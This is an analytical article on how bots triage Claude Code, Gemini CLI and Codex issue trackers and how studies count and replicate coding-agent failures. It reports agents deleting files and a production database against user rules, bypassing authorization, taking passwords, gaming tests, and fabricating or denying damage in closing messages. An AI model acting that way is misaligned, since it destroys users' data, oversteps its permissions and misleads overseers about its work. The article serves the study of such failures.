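In the Gemini CLI and Claude Code trackers, a language model sorts new issues before any employee has to read them, so an issue may be labeled or even closed without any human judgment.

### Labels and requests for details

As soon as someone opens an issue for Google's Gemini CLI, a Gemini model reads the title and text and adds three labels, according to the project's *Automation and triage processes* as it stood in July 2026. The labels give the part of the program concerned, the kind of issue (such as bug or question), and a priority from P0, the most urgent, to P3. The model can also add `status/need-information` if the report lacks logs or steps to reproduce the problem, and `status/need-retesting` if the reported version of the tool is more than six releases old.

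The model bases the priority on the impact that the reporter describes. In issue 4586, Gupta first reported that his files were gone, then later said he had found them in `C:\`. His first account warranted a higher priority than his second, even though the disk may not have changed in between.

Asking for a retest makes sense for a crash that happens every time. It is less useful for a deletion that depended on a model's decision, because one harmless run in the new version doesn't show that the report was wrong about the old one.

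Every hour, a second bot looks for issues that have no labels or still have `status/need-triage`, and sorts those too. Issue 19729, about the deleted `.git.bak` folder, still had that label and no reply from the maintainers. The hourly run either failed on this issue or didn't remove the label, so the label doesn't reflect anyone's opinion of the report.

In May 2026 a Claude model labeled new issues in Claude Code's tracker. When an issue receives the label `needs-repro`, a script posts a comment that Anthropic wrote in advance. The comment begins "We weren't able to reproduce this", even if nobody has tried to. In the comment for `needs-info`, Anthropic asks for the version, the operating system and any error messages or logs, but doesn't mention the user's prompt or the permission mode.

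Codex's maintainers also ask for details in the discussion, sometimes after a user has uploaded the logs. If OpenAI automates triage through GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, the rules are files in the Codex repository, so readers can recover old versions, as they can for the issue form.

### Duplicates, deadlines and locked threads

Claude Code's tracker had these deadlines in May 2026:

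| Label or comment | What it means | Time until a bot closes the issue |
|---|---|---|
| `invalid` | The issue doesn't appear to be about Claude Code | 3 days |
| Possible duplicate | A bot has found similar issues | 3 days |
| `needs-repro` | The report needs steps to reproduce | 7 days |
| `needs-info` | The report needs other details | 7 days |
| `stale` | Nobody has updated the issue for 14 days | 14 more days |
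| `autoclose` | The issue is marked for automatic closing | 14 days |

A reporter can stop the bot from closing an issue as a duplicate by commenting or by giving the bot's comment a thumbs-down. For the other labels, a comment from any human prevents closing, and an issue with at least ten thumbs-up is exempt. Seven days after an issue closes, another bot locks it so that ordinary users can no longer comment.

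Suppose a user reports on June 1 that Claude Code deleted a folder, and nobody replies. A script marks the issue stale on June 15 and closes it on June 29, and a separate bot locks it on July 6. By default, Claude Code deletes the session log after 30 days, so the best evidence disappears around July 1. Someone who has the same problem in mid-July can't add a log to the locked issue and has to open a new one.

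The script that Anthropic uses to close such issues checks only dates, labels, thumbs-up and comments. Its message to the reporter begins "Closing for now", but it gives GitHub the reason "not planned", which a reader could easily mistake for a sign that Anthropic had considered the report and decided against a fix.

Before a change in about February 2026, the script ignored comments posted after the stale label, so it closed active issues, such as 11792, even when users had answered the warning. According to Anthropic's notes on the change, the exemption for issues with ten thumbs-up had covered only feature requests. Older bug reports closed for "inactivity" may therefore have had an active discussion and many supporters.

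Detecting duplicates is harder for misbehavior than for crashes, which often come with an identical error message. Two people can both report that Claude Code emptied their user folder, though one loss came from a tilde in a command and the other from a Windows junction. If a bot treats the second report as a duplicate, it asks the reporter to close the new issue and give the older one a thumbs-up. A thumbs-up records that another person was affected, but not their version, command or log. Researchers who want those details have to read the closed duplicates too.

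AI Productivity, a website that cites an independent analysis of the tracker, reports that bots had closed about 37.5% of Claude Code's roughly 26,000 closed issues as duplicates and another 11.6% as stale. Even if these second-hand figures are right, the other half includes every issue a person closed for any reason, and only some of those closures were fixes.

Claude Code's deadlines are also short. The example in GitHub's *Closing inactive issues* waits 30 days before the first warning and 14 more before closing an issue. The maintainers of Next.js, a framework for building websites, first waited two years and later 18 months, and still found inactivity a poor guide to whether an issue mattered. A quiet issue might describe a problem they had since fixed or a real bug that nobody had looked at again.

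A reader can check whether a closed issue led to a fix by looking for a merged pull request. This is easiest for Gemini CLI, because Google wants almost every pull request to name the issue it addresses, and merged changes go into the next nightly build. An outsider can read the change and test it. For Claude Code, readers usually have only the release notes.

An assigned developer is a weaker sign. In Gemini CLI's tracker, outside volunteers can take on issues labeled `help wanted`, and a bot unassigns them after seven days if they haven't submitted a pull request ready for review.

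Evidence that a report was wrong also has to come from the discussion, because a bot's closing message doesn't provide it. In Claude Code issue 40710, the reporter traced the repeated resets to their own tool, which refutes the original diagnosis.

### Who is held responsible

Chen and colleagues examined how developers responded to 255 issues in which a failure depended on something the model wrote. The issues come from Codex, Gemini CLI and two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. All of them had attracted some discussion or a pull request, so issues that developers ignored completely are probably more common in the trackers as a whole than in this sample.

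| What the model did | Issues | Merged change to the harness | Developer attributed it to the model | Developer engaged, no clear repair target | No developer engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds of behavior | 255 | 62 | 39 | 116 | 38 |
| Ignored instructions | 67 | 11 | 22 | 24 | 10 |
| Made fabricated statements | 20 | 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| Used unexpected values in tool calls | 62 | 22 | 5 | 28 | 7 |
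| Answered in the wrong format | 49 | 18 | 5 | 17 | 9 |

Most often, a developer asked for more information or closed a proposed change without settling where the fix belonged. Reports of ignored instructions and fabricated statements led to merged changes much less often than reports of badly formed tool calls.

Users mostly wanted a change to the harness. In 114 of the 255 issues, a user submitted one as a pull request. In another 54, users blamed the harness, alone or together with the model. They blamed the model alone in only seven, and took no position in the remaining 80. Maintainers merged a change in 43 of the 114 issues with a user's pull request.

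Part of the disagreement is about what ordinary code can check. In Gemini CLI issue 533, the model asked to read a file without giving a path. The merged fix rejects such calls, which the harness can do without knowing what the user wanted. In LangChain issue 11408, the model had to answer YES or NO but wrote "Not relevant (NO)", so the developers made the harness accept that answer.

An agent that ignores "don't change existing code" may send a valid request to edit a file. To block the edit, the harness would have to interpret the instruction and compare it with the edit, which is the kind of task the model has just failed at. This helps explain why OpenAI's developers pointed to the model in Codex issues 5807 and 10828, where users had asked for a file-version check and a notification.

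The users' proposals were narrower, though, because neither would require the harness to understand an instruction. Such checks would miss many cases and sometimes interrupt harmless work, but users would get them with the tool's next release, without waiting for a better model.

Chen and colleagues report a clear mismatch between users and developers, but direct conflict was fairly rare. In 19 of the 255 issues (7%), users wanted a harness fix and a developer attributed the problem to the model. Many more users got no clear answer. Of the 19 issues, ten concerned ignored instructions and two concerned fabricated statements.

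Developers can change the harness to compensate for a model's mistake, so a merged change to the harness doesn't prove that the harness caused the failure. In LangChain issue 12077, the model kept putting the text `SQLQuery:` in front of a database query, and the developers made the harness remove it.

When maintainers attribute a failure to the model, what they can do about it also depends on who trains the model. OpenAI and Google train the models that their tools use by default, so the tools' developers can pass a complaint on to colleagues. LangChain and CrewAI users connect models from many companies, and the maintainers can't retrain those models.

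### Why a failure is hard to reproduce

Even a developer who wants to fix the problem often can't reproduce it, because the model's answers vary from run to run. If a model makes a mistake in 5% of runs, a developer who runs it twenty times has about a 36% chance of never seeing the mistake.

Reproducing a reported failure can require the earlier conversation as well as the last prompt. In Codex issue 5957, the agent forgot its edits after a compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary. A developer who starts a new session and types the same request won't trigger a compaction, and even after a long session the new summary may happen to mention the edits.

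The state of the project matters in a similar way. The agent in Gemini CLI issue 19729 would have had nothing to repair and no backup to delete if it had been working in an ordinary submodule.

A company can also retire the model that made the mistake, and a developer who selects a model by an alias such as "Fable" may test a newer one without realizing it.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by replaying a recorded response instead of running the task again. Chen and colleagues recommend tests that preserve or imitate the model's response, including the exact tool call that exposed the fault. The two methods answer different questions:

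- A replay gives the harness the recorded response and tests what the harness does with it. It needs no access to the model, so it still works after the company has retired the model.
- A rerun gives a model the same task many times and measures how often the model makes the mistake.

The commit message in Gemini CLI issue 3037 is a good candidate for a replay. A developer can send the harness the same tool call, backticks included, and check whether words disappear from the message. If they do, the fault is in how the harness handles the text, and the developer can repeat the test after changing the code.

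For issue 19729, a developer could use version 0.23.0 and a disposable copy of the project to replay the command that deleted `.git.bak`. Trying different approval settings would show when the harness prompts for permission, which is unclear from the report. To measure how often a model issues a command to delete the backup, the developer would have to rerun the repair, not just the command.

A replay of a recorded session becomes unreliable once the new harness responds differently from the old one. If the new harness refuses a deletion that the old one allowed, the model's next recorded message no longer fits, because it followed a successful deletion. Finding out how the agent would react to the refusal requires running a live model.

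### ROGUE-AI and the rebuilding of reported incidents

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. The project it describes, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds publicly reported incidents and runs current models on them. Some are attacks, but others resemble the complaints in the trackers, where an agent does damage during an ordinary task.

One example is the July 2025 incident in which the coding agent of Replit, a programming platform, deleted a customer's production database, the one that its live service used. The user had told the agent to make no changes without permission. ROGUE-AI handled the report in these steps:

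1. An AI agent compared the report with the most detailed source available. Across the whole project, this step corrected 76 of 253 incident records and found two that their sources contradicted.
2. Another agent wrote down the report's claim: the task, the hazard, the harmful action and the damage. Here the hazard was that the agent's development work shared a database with the live site.
3. A third agent built two offline copies of the situation. In the first, the project's tests use the production database, so running them wipes 1,206 records. In the second, the control, the tests use a temporary database.
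4. A model from another company reviewed the build, and ordinary code checked it.
5. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek worked on the task, normally three times each per copy. After each session, code examined the database to see whether the records were still there.

For each model, the quantity of interest is a difference between two probabilities:

effect of the hazard = P(damage with the hazard) − P(damage without it)

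Wang and colleagues set five conditions for a valid replication.

| Condition | How it applies to the Replit case |
|---|---|
| Some course of action can cause the damage | A deliberately reckless script wipes the production records |
| The damage can't happen without the hazard | The same script does no damage in the control |
| The two copies differ only in the hazard | Only the database that the tests use is different |
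| Normal work leads to the hazard | A programmer would normally run the tests to check a fix |
| The details come from the report or its sources | The builder adds no extra rule, pressure or hint |

If a replication meets the first three conditions, the difference in damage is an estimate of the hazard's effect. The last two conditions determine whether readers can learn anything about the original incident from the result.

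In the Replit case, the models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions. The rate varied widely between models, and GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records, even in 60 further sessions.

Wang and colleagues report reproducing the damage in 89% of 108 replications. This figure includes attacks, and a replication counts as a success if even one session causes damage. It also includes successes with older or weaker models, or after they gave the agent more turns or restored a missing detail.

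The paper doesn't give a separate total for coding incidents without an attacker. The closest figure is for two groups, destructive actions and cloud operations, where 22 of the 29 replications eventually reproduced the incident, though these groups may include some attacks. Across the 48 replications without an attacker, which also include agents for other kinds of work, the five models caused damage in 20% to 31% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls.

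### Which details made the difference

Issue 32637 in Claude Code's tracker describes one of the most repeatable failures. It involves Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work and files. Apple's iCloud service can move a file's contents to its servers and leave an empty placeholder on the user's computer. According to the report, Cowork copied such placeholders and then deleted the originals with `rm -rf`.

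Wang and colleagues tested this case in the command-line tools themselves, without permission prompts. Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 each lost the files in all three sessions but lost none in the controls. In nine other replications of destructive actions, neither tool caused damage in 27 sessions. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, which they tested in their own software, did not make the iCloud mistake. Someone who reran the task only with that model might wrongly doubt an accurate report.

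The title of issue 32637 includes the two commands and the zero-byte iCloud files, which is most of what someone needs to recreate the hazard. The reports behind the seven failed replications describe the harmful command but little of the session before it, so anyone recreating those cases has to guess which earlier messages and tool results led the agent to run it.

Reports also seldom include the model's version, the built-in instructions or the tool output just before the mistake. Of these, the tool output may be the most useful. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in how often damage occurred, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. This suggests that a reporter should describe the files and the task at least as carefully as the model. The model's version may still matter, because the figures include attacks and all five models are fairly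 recent.

The agent's closing message is a poor substitute for a filed report. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the damage in 77 of its 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49.

A successful replication shows that the reported cause can produce the damage with the models tested, but not that it did so on the user's machine. A failed one doesn't refute the report. When a different model rebuilt 11 incidents from the same records without seeing the first versions, only six matched the first versions on whether the hazard caused damage. The result of a replication can therefore depend heavily on how the builder fills the gaps in a report.

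The experiments are also relevant to the argument over model and harness. Wang and colleagues took cases in which the models repeatedly caused damage, mostly without an attacker, and added a warning after each tool result. When the warning named both the hazard and its consequence, every model did less damage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused damage in only one of its 40 sessions, and none of the other four models did so in more than 62% of theirs. The damage rate was between 83% and 98% with a neutral note of the same length, and between 67% and 80% with a repeat of the user's rule.

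These results support the users' view that software around the model can prevent damage without retraining it. But the people who wrote the warnings already knew the hazard from the report, while a harness would have to recognize the hazard on an unfamiliar computer before the agent acted.

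## How many issues describe misbehavior, and what do the counts mean?

Three research groups counted reports of this kind in 2026, and their totals come to about 10%, 3% and 8%. These percentages do not estimate the same thing, because each group started with different issues, discarded different ones and counted a different kind of failure.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Al Hasan and Biswas | Chen and colleagues |
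|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2026 | May 2026 | July 2026 |
| Trackers | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | 13 repositories, including Claude Code and Code Llama | Codex, Gemini CLI, LangChain, CrewAI |
| Issues at the start | 26,675 | 16,586 | 32,373 |
| Issues that people read | 6,051 closed issues with a bug label | 789 candidates that language models selected | 3,037 bug reports with enough discussion |
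| Issues kept | 3,864 genuine bugs | 547 safety failures | 255 failures that depended on the model's response |
| Agreement between readers (1 is perfect) | 0.82 | 0.93 and 1.00 | None reported |

### Where 10%, 3% and 8% come from

- 385 ÷ 3,864 = 10.0%. This is the share of closed bugs that Zhang and colleagues traced to the model's logic and behavior.
- 547 ÷ 16,586 = 3.3%. This is the share of all collected issues that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed as safety failures, by which they mean unintended harm during ordinary use.
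- 255 ÷ 3,037 = 8.4%. This is the share of discussed bug reports in which Chen and colleagues found that the failure depended on a particular response from the model. For Codex and Gemini CLI alone, the figure is 172 ÷ 2,164, or 7.9%.

None of the three numerators is a count of misbehavior. The 385 bugs in the 10% figure, for example, include 80 failures to recognize the user's model or subscription, and an agent that gets the subscription wrong has not gone beyond its task. Of the rest, 145 concern ignored instructions, 122 incorrect output, 22 invented features and 16 content filters.

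The 172 cases from Codex and Gemini CLI include 60 ignored instructions and 18 fabricated statements. Most of the others are faults such as badly formed tool calls and empty replies. The 547 safety failures include 41 with insecure code, which may still do exactly what the user asked.

The percentage also depends on the denominator. The 172 issues make up 7.9% of the discussed reports, 3.3% of the 5,230 bug reports whose steps involved the model, and 0.8% of all 21,185 issues in the two trackers. The last two figures are minimums, because Chen and colleagues did not read the reports with little discussion.

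All three groups counted ignored instructions, so that category allows a closer comparison.

| Study | Ignored instructions | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 145 | 3,864 closed bugs | 3.8% |
| Chen and colleagues, two CLIs | 60 | 2,164 discussed bug reports | 2.8% |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 221 | 16,586 collected issues | 1.3% |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 221 | 547 confirmed safety failures | 40.4% |

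The first three shares are fairly close. The 40.4% covers only reports counted as safety failures, and is the share of those that involve a broken instruction. It doesn't mean that agents ignore 40% of their instructions.

Adding up categories within one study can also count the same bug more than once. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the 145 ignored instructions are root causes, while the 38 unrequested changes and 45 claims of actions that never happened are symptoms. Each bug has both a cause and a symptom, so one report can appear in two of these counts. A separate security category contains 41 reports of actions without authorization. Depending on the overlap, the four counts cover between 145 and 269 bugs, or 3.8% to 7.0% of the total.

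### How a filter changes the share

A filter raises the share of misbehavior if it keeps those reports more often than others, and lowers it if it keeps them less often. Let *s* be the true share among all reports, *a* the probability that the filter keeps a report of misbehavior, and *b* the probability that it keeps any other report. Then:

share after filtering = *sa* ÷ (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

Suppose 5% of the reports in a tracker describe misbehavior. If a study's filter is twice as likely to keep these reports as others, they will make up 9.5% of the filtered sample. If it is half as likely to keep them, they will make up 2.6%. Two studies of the same tracker could therefore report shares that differ by a factor of almost four without either making a mistake.

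Zhang and colleagues read only closed issues, so that each report would come with enough discussion or confirmation of a defect. Closure is a less reliable sign of either in a tracker where bots close inactive issues. The filter also excludes reports that maintainers leave open, such as Gemini CLI issue 19729. It lowers the measured share of misbehavior if maintainers tend to leave complaints about the model open because they have no fix for them, and raises it if they close such complaints quickly because the harness isn't at fault.

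Requiring a bug label affected the three tools very differently. Closed issues with the label made up 49% of Codex's tracker, 24% of Claude Code's and 8% of Gemini CLI's. The 8% probably understates the share of Gemini CLI issues that report bugs, since Chen and colleagues, who searched for keywords and included open issues, classed 35% as bug reports. Most of those were presumably open or lacked the label when Zhang and colleagues collected their data.

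Zhang and colleagues left out occasional model errors, which almost certainly lowers their count. They might not have counted an issue from a user whose agent broke a rule once, even if the results were serious.

Including only issues with discussion could raise or lower the share that describe misbehavior. Strangers are likely to comment on a report of a deleted home directory, but a complaint that the agent ignored a style rule may get no comments, even if thousands of people have the same problem.

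Al Hasan and Biswas had three language models judge every issue, and people read only the 789 that a majority flagged. They rejected 242 of these, including setup mistakes and feature requests presented as safety concerns. If 1% of the 15,797 issues that nobody read described safety failures, the total would rise from 547 to about 705. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that their method favors precision, so it may miss poorly documented cases.

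They had also dropped six agent frameworks at the start because ordinary tool and usage problems dominated their trackers. This is a sensible way to find safety failures, but it raises the share of safety failures among the remaining issues.

Al Hasan and Biswas write that the incidents from their 13 repositories are concentrated in a few active tools, such as Claude Code, and attribute this to the tools' popularity. All 19 issues that they cite individually come from Claude Code's tracker. Zhang and colleagues counted 14,804 issues in that tracker. If Al Hasan and Biswas collected all of it at about the same time, it supplied roughly nine in ten of their 16,586 issues. Their results are therefore probably best read as mostly about Claude Code.

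### Agreement between readers

The agreement scores are values of Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two readers agreed with how often they would have agreed by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

When Zhang and colleagues judged whether each issue belonged in the study, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.82 (kappa). They kept 64% of the 6,051 issues. Two readers who each accepted 64% at random would agree 54% of the time, so a kappa of 0.82 corresponds to agreement on about 92% of the issues. The other 8% is about 500 issues, more than the 385 they traced to the model. They settled these disagreements by discussion.

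This score applies to decisions about whether to include an issue, not about what caused it. Deciding whether a report describes a real bug is usually easier than deciding whether the model or the harness caused it, especially for a closed-source tool.

Al Hasan and Biswas trained two further annotators on 100 issues. The annotators then labeled sets of 30 and 39 issues, and their agreement scores with the first author were 0.93 and 1.00. These scores are excellent, but the sets are small and the annotators had just practised with the first author, whose labels served as the standard.

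Chen and colleagues developed their categories on small samples. Two of them then split the remaining 95% of the issues, so in most cases one person made the initial decision. They discussed uncertain cases, but without an agreement score, readers can't tell how often a second person would have chosen a different label.

High agreement among readers doesn't make a report true either. Before the reporter of Claude Code issue 40710 posted a correction, trained readers could all have agreed that it described a destructive operation by Claude Code.

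### One issue, several labels

Al Hasan and Biswas let an issue have more than one label. Their five categories closest to misbehavior are these:

| Category | Issues | Share of 547 | Research papers on it, out of 185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint and instruction violations | 221 | 40.4% | 2 |
| Destructive operations | 134 | 24.5% | 0 |
| Authorization bypasses (getting around an access control or permission boundary) | 100 | 18.3% | 0 |
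| Deception | 86 | 15.7% | 0 |
| Fabrication | 53 | 9.7% | 0 |

The counts add up to 594, 47 more than the number of issues, so some issues must be in at least two rows. The three largest categories may account for the majority of the failures, as Al Hasan and Biswas write, but the totals don't prove it. Those categories would cover 455 issues (83%) if they never overlapped, but only 221 (40%) if every destructive operation and authorization bypass also broke an instruction.

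The same problem affects a figure for misleading reports by agents. Al Hasan and Biswas add the counts for deception (86), fabrication (53) and false assurance (50), and describe the total as 189 incidents. But 189 is the number of labels, and the number of incidents is lower if any issue has more than one of these labels.

Al Hasan and Biswas report two different counts for fabrication. The table has 53 issues, but they also report 60 instances during bug fixing alone. The larger figure comes from a separate description of what the agent did in each case, where "fabrication" evidently had a broader meaning or one issue could include several instances. Anyone who quotes a count from this study should name the category it belongs to.

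Counts of causes deserve more caution than counts of behavior. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute 244 incidents at least partly to a failure to prioritize instructions, and 122 to "reward exploitation", in which the agent pursues a visible sign of success, such as a passing test, instead of solving the problem. For both categories, their main example quotes the agent's own explanation of its behavior, which is weak evidence of a cause.

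They also tried to separate the model's faults from those of the surrounding software in a sample of 15 incidents, and attributed nine of the incidents to the model. They call this preliminary. With so few cases, the model's true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths.

### What "high" and "critical" mean

Al Hasan and Biswas rated each incident from 1 to 5. A trivial matter of style gets 1, harder maintenance gets 2, and hidden damage, such as a disabled check, gets 3. A rating of 4 ("high") means severe harm that takes a lot of manual work to repair, and 5 ("critical") means immediate, irreversible harm. They rated 176 incidents high and 150 critical. These 326 incidents are 60% of the confirmed incidents but 2% of the issues they collected.

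The 60% figure applies to failures that people reported and the researchers confirmed. Few users open an issue over an odd variable name, so less serious failures are mostly missing. Al Hasan and Biswas also note that issue trackers overrepresent severe and visible failures.

The ratings also depend on the reporter's account. One example of critical harm is Claude Code issue 6787, in which the agent reportedly deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 lines that didn't work. If the reporter got these numbers from `git diff`, as people often do, Git still had the deleted lines and the loss was not irreversible. The rating for Gemini CLI issue 4586 would likewise depend on whether the rater had read Gupta's follow-up.

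Some of the incidents may not have caused the harm in question. Al Hasan and Biswas illustrate lost functionality with Claude Code issue 9551, in which an agent relied on an instruction file that was eight days out of date and proposed deleting a working login system. This was a near miss, and the agent is quoted as saying "I would have broken a working production system". Near misses belong in a safety study, but a total that includes them can't be read as a count of actual damage.

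The ratings are more informative for comparing kinds of tasks. Of the failures during bug fixing, 65.1% were rated high or critical, as were 68.4% of those during setup and configuration. More than half of the failures during optimization or documentation work were rated 3 or lower. This fits the idea that mistakes do more harm when an agent is changing a working system. Bug fixing and setup account for over 65% of the incidents, but this doesn't show that agents fail more often at these tasks, which may also make up much of what people ask agents to do.

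### Why the counts give no rate per session

A tracker contains complaints but no record of the sessions that went well. The number of reports depends on at least three quantities:

reports = sessions × failures per session × share of failures that users report

Only the number of reports is public in the tracker. The following invented example shows how little it reveals about the failure rate.

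| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in a month | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Sessions in which the agent deletes wanted files | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Resulting deletions | 100 | 100 |
| Share that users report | 20% | 20% |
| Issues | 20 | 20 |

The trackers look the same, but a session with tool B is ten times as likely to end in a deletion.

It is just as hard to find out what share of failures users report, and the share differs between kinds of misbehavior. Users are more likely to notice a missing folder than a false claim about tests, but they may not report the loss if they recover their files from a backup. The counts of 134 destructive operations and 86 cases of deception therefore don't show which is more common.

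Duplicates inflate a raw count, and both Zhang and colleagues and Al Hasan and Biswas removed them. Removing duplicates is right for counting different faults but not for estimating how many users had a problem, because a fault that affected 50 people then counts the same as a fault that affected one.

Publicity changes the share of failures that people report. If a news story about deleted files raises that share from 5% to 20%, the number of issues quadruples even though the agent behaves as before. The story may also lead users to blame the agent for a loss that another program caused.

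Comparing tools by their share of model-related bugs doesn't solve the problem, because the share also depends on how many other bugs users report. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the share of bugs traced to the model's logic and behavior is 6.8% for Claude Code, 13.1% for Gemini CLI and 15.4% for Codex. These figures don't show that Codex's model misbehaved more than twice as often as Claude Code's. If OpenAI halved the number of login and installation faults in Codex, the model's share of the remaining bugs would go up without any change in the model.

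### Counting sessions instead

To estimate a rate, researchers need to start from sessions, including those in which nothing went wrong. Tang and colleagues did this in May 2026, studying 20,574 coding-agent sessions. SyFI's compaction figures also come from a sample of sessions, so they can show how often compaction happens in that sample, while a tracker can show only that some users complained about it.

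A sample of 20,574 sessions is large enough to measure common behavior quite precisely. If an agent ignored an instruction in 1% of them, or about 206 sessions, the margin of error would be about ±0.14 percentage points. This assumes that the sessions are independent and typical, but one person may contribute hundreds of similar sessions, and people who agree to share their records may use agents differently from those who don't.

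The same sample is too small to measure the rate of rare disasters. If an agent deletes a home directory once in 100,000 sessions, researchers should expect 0.2 cases in 20,574 sessions and would most likely find none. Finding none would show only that the true rate is probably below about 1 in 6,900. At that upper limit, a tool with a million sessions a day would delete about 145 home directories a day.

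An issue tracker collects reports from any user of the tool who is willing to file one. It can therefore include failures that are too rare to appear in a sample of sessions, although it can't show how rare they are.

Researchers who study sessions still have to decide what counts as misbehavior, but they can find false claims that users never noticed, which is a major advantage over studying issues.

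### What the counts can support

One well-documented issue is enough to show that a failure can happen. Similar reports add much more support if they come from different people with different computers than if they repeat the same story.

A collection of issues can also show how varied the failures are, and small categories are as useful for this as large ones. Al Hasan and Biswas identified 33 types of risk from issues and research papers together. Only two of their incidents concern excessive cloud resources. In one, an agent set up a database at $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data, and the user discovered it six months later from a $2,400 bill. Another report describes an agent that took passwords from a local settings file while investigating a login error. Developers who read these cases learn to check for both failures, which a test of the finished code would probably miss.

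None of the 185 papers in the table above covered destructive operations, although users reported them 134 times. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that counts of papers and user reports measure different things, but the comparison suggests that researchers had neglected a failure that users considered important.

Counts can also help detect a change after a release, if a researcher compares the suspected failure with a kind of report that the release shouldn't have affected. Suppose a tracker receives 20 reports of deleted files and 200 of login failures in the month before a release. If the counts rise to 60 and 600 the next month, the tool probably has more users or they are reporting more. If they rise to 60 and 210, something specific to deletions has changed. The cause could be the model, the harness, a default permission setting or a news story, so the researcher would still have to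 read the reports and check the version in each one.

In the monthly figures from Al Hasan and Biswas, the number of labels rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July and 182 in August, fell to 99 in October and reached 179 in December. Without knowing how many people were using the tools, a reader can't tell whether agents got worse in August or better in October.

Labels for forgetting the earlier context of a session fell from 16 in October to 7 in December, while the total number of labels rose from 99 to 179. The category's share of all labels dropped from 16% to 4%, which growth in the number of users doesn't explain. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that models with room for longer conversations may be the reason, but they can't test this because the reports don't consistently name the model version.

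They say the decline continued into January 2026, which has five labels. However, they looked up their cited issues on January 7. If they stopped collecting around then, five labels in a week would be a rate of about 22 a month, the same as at the September peak.
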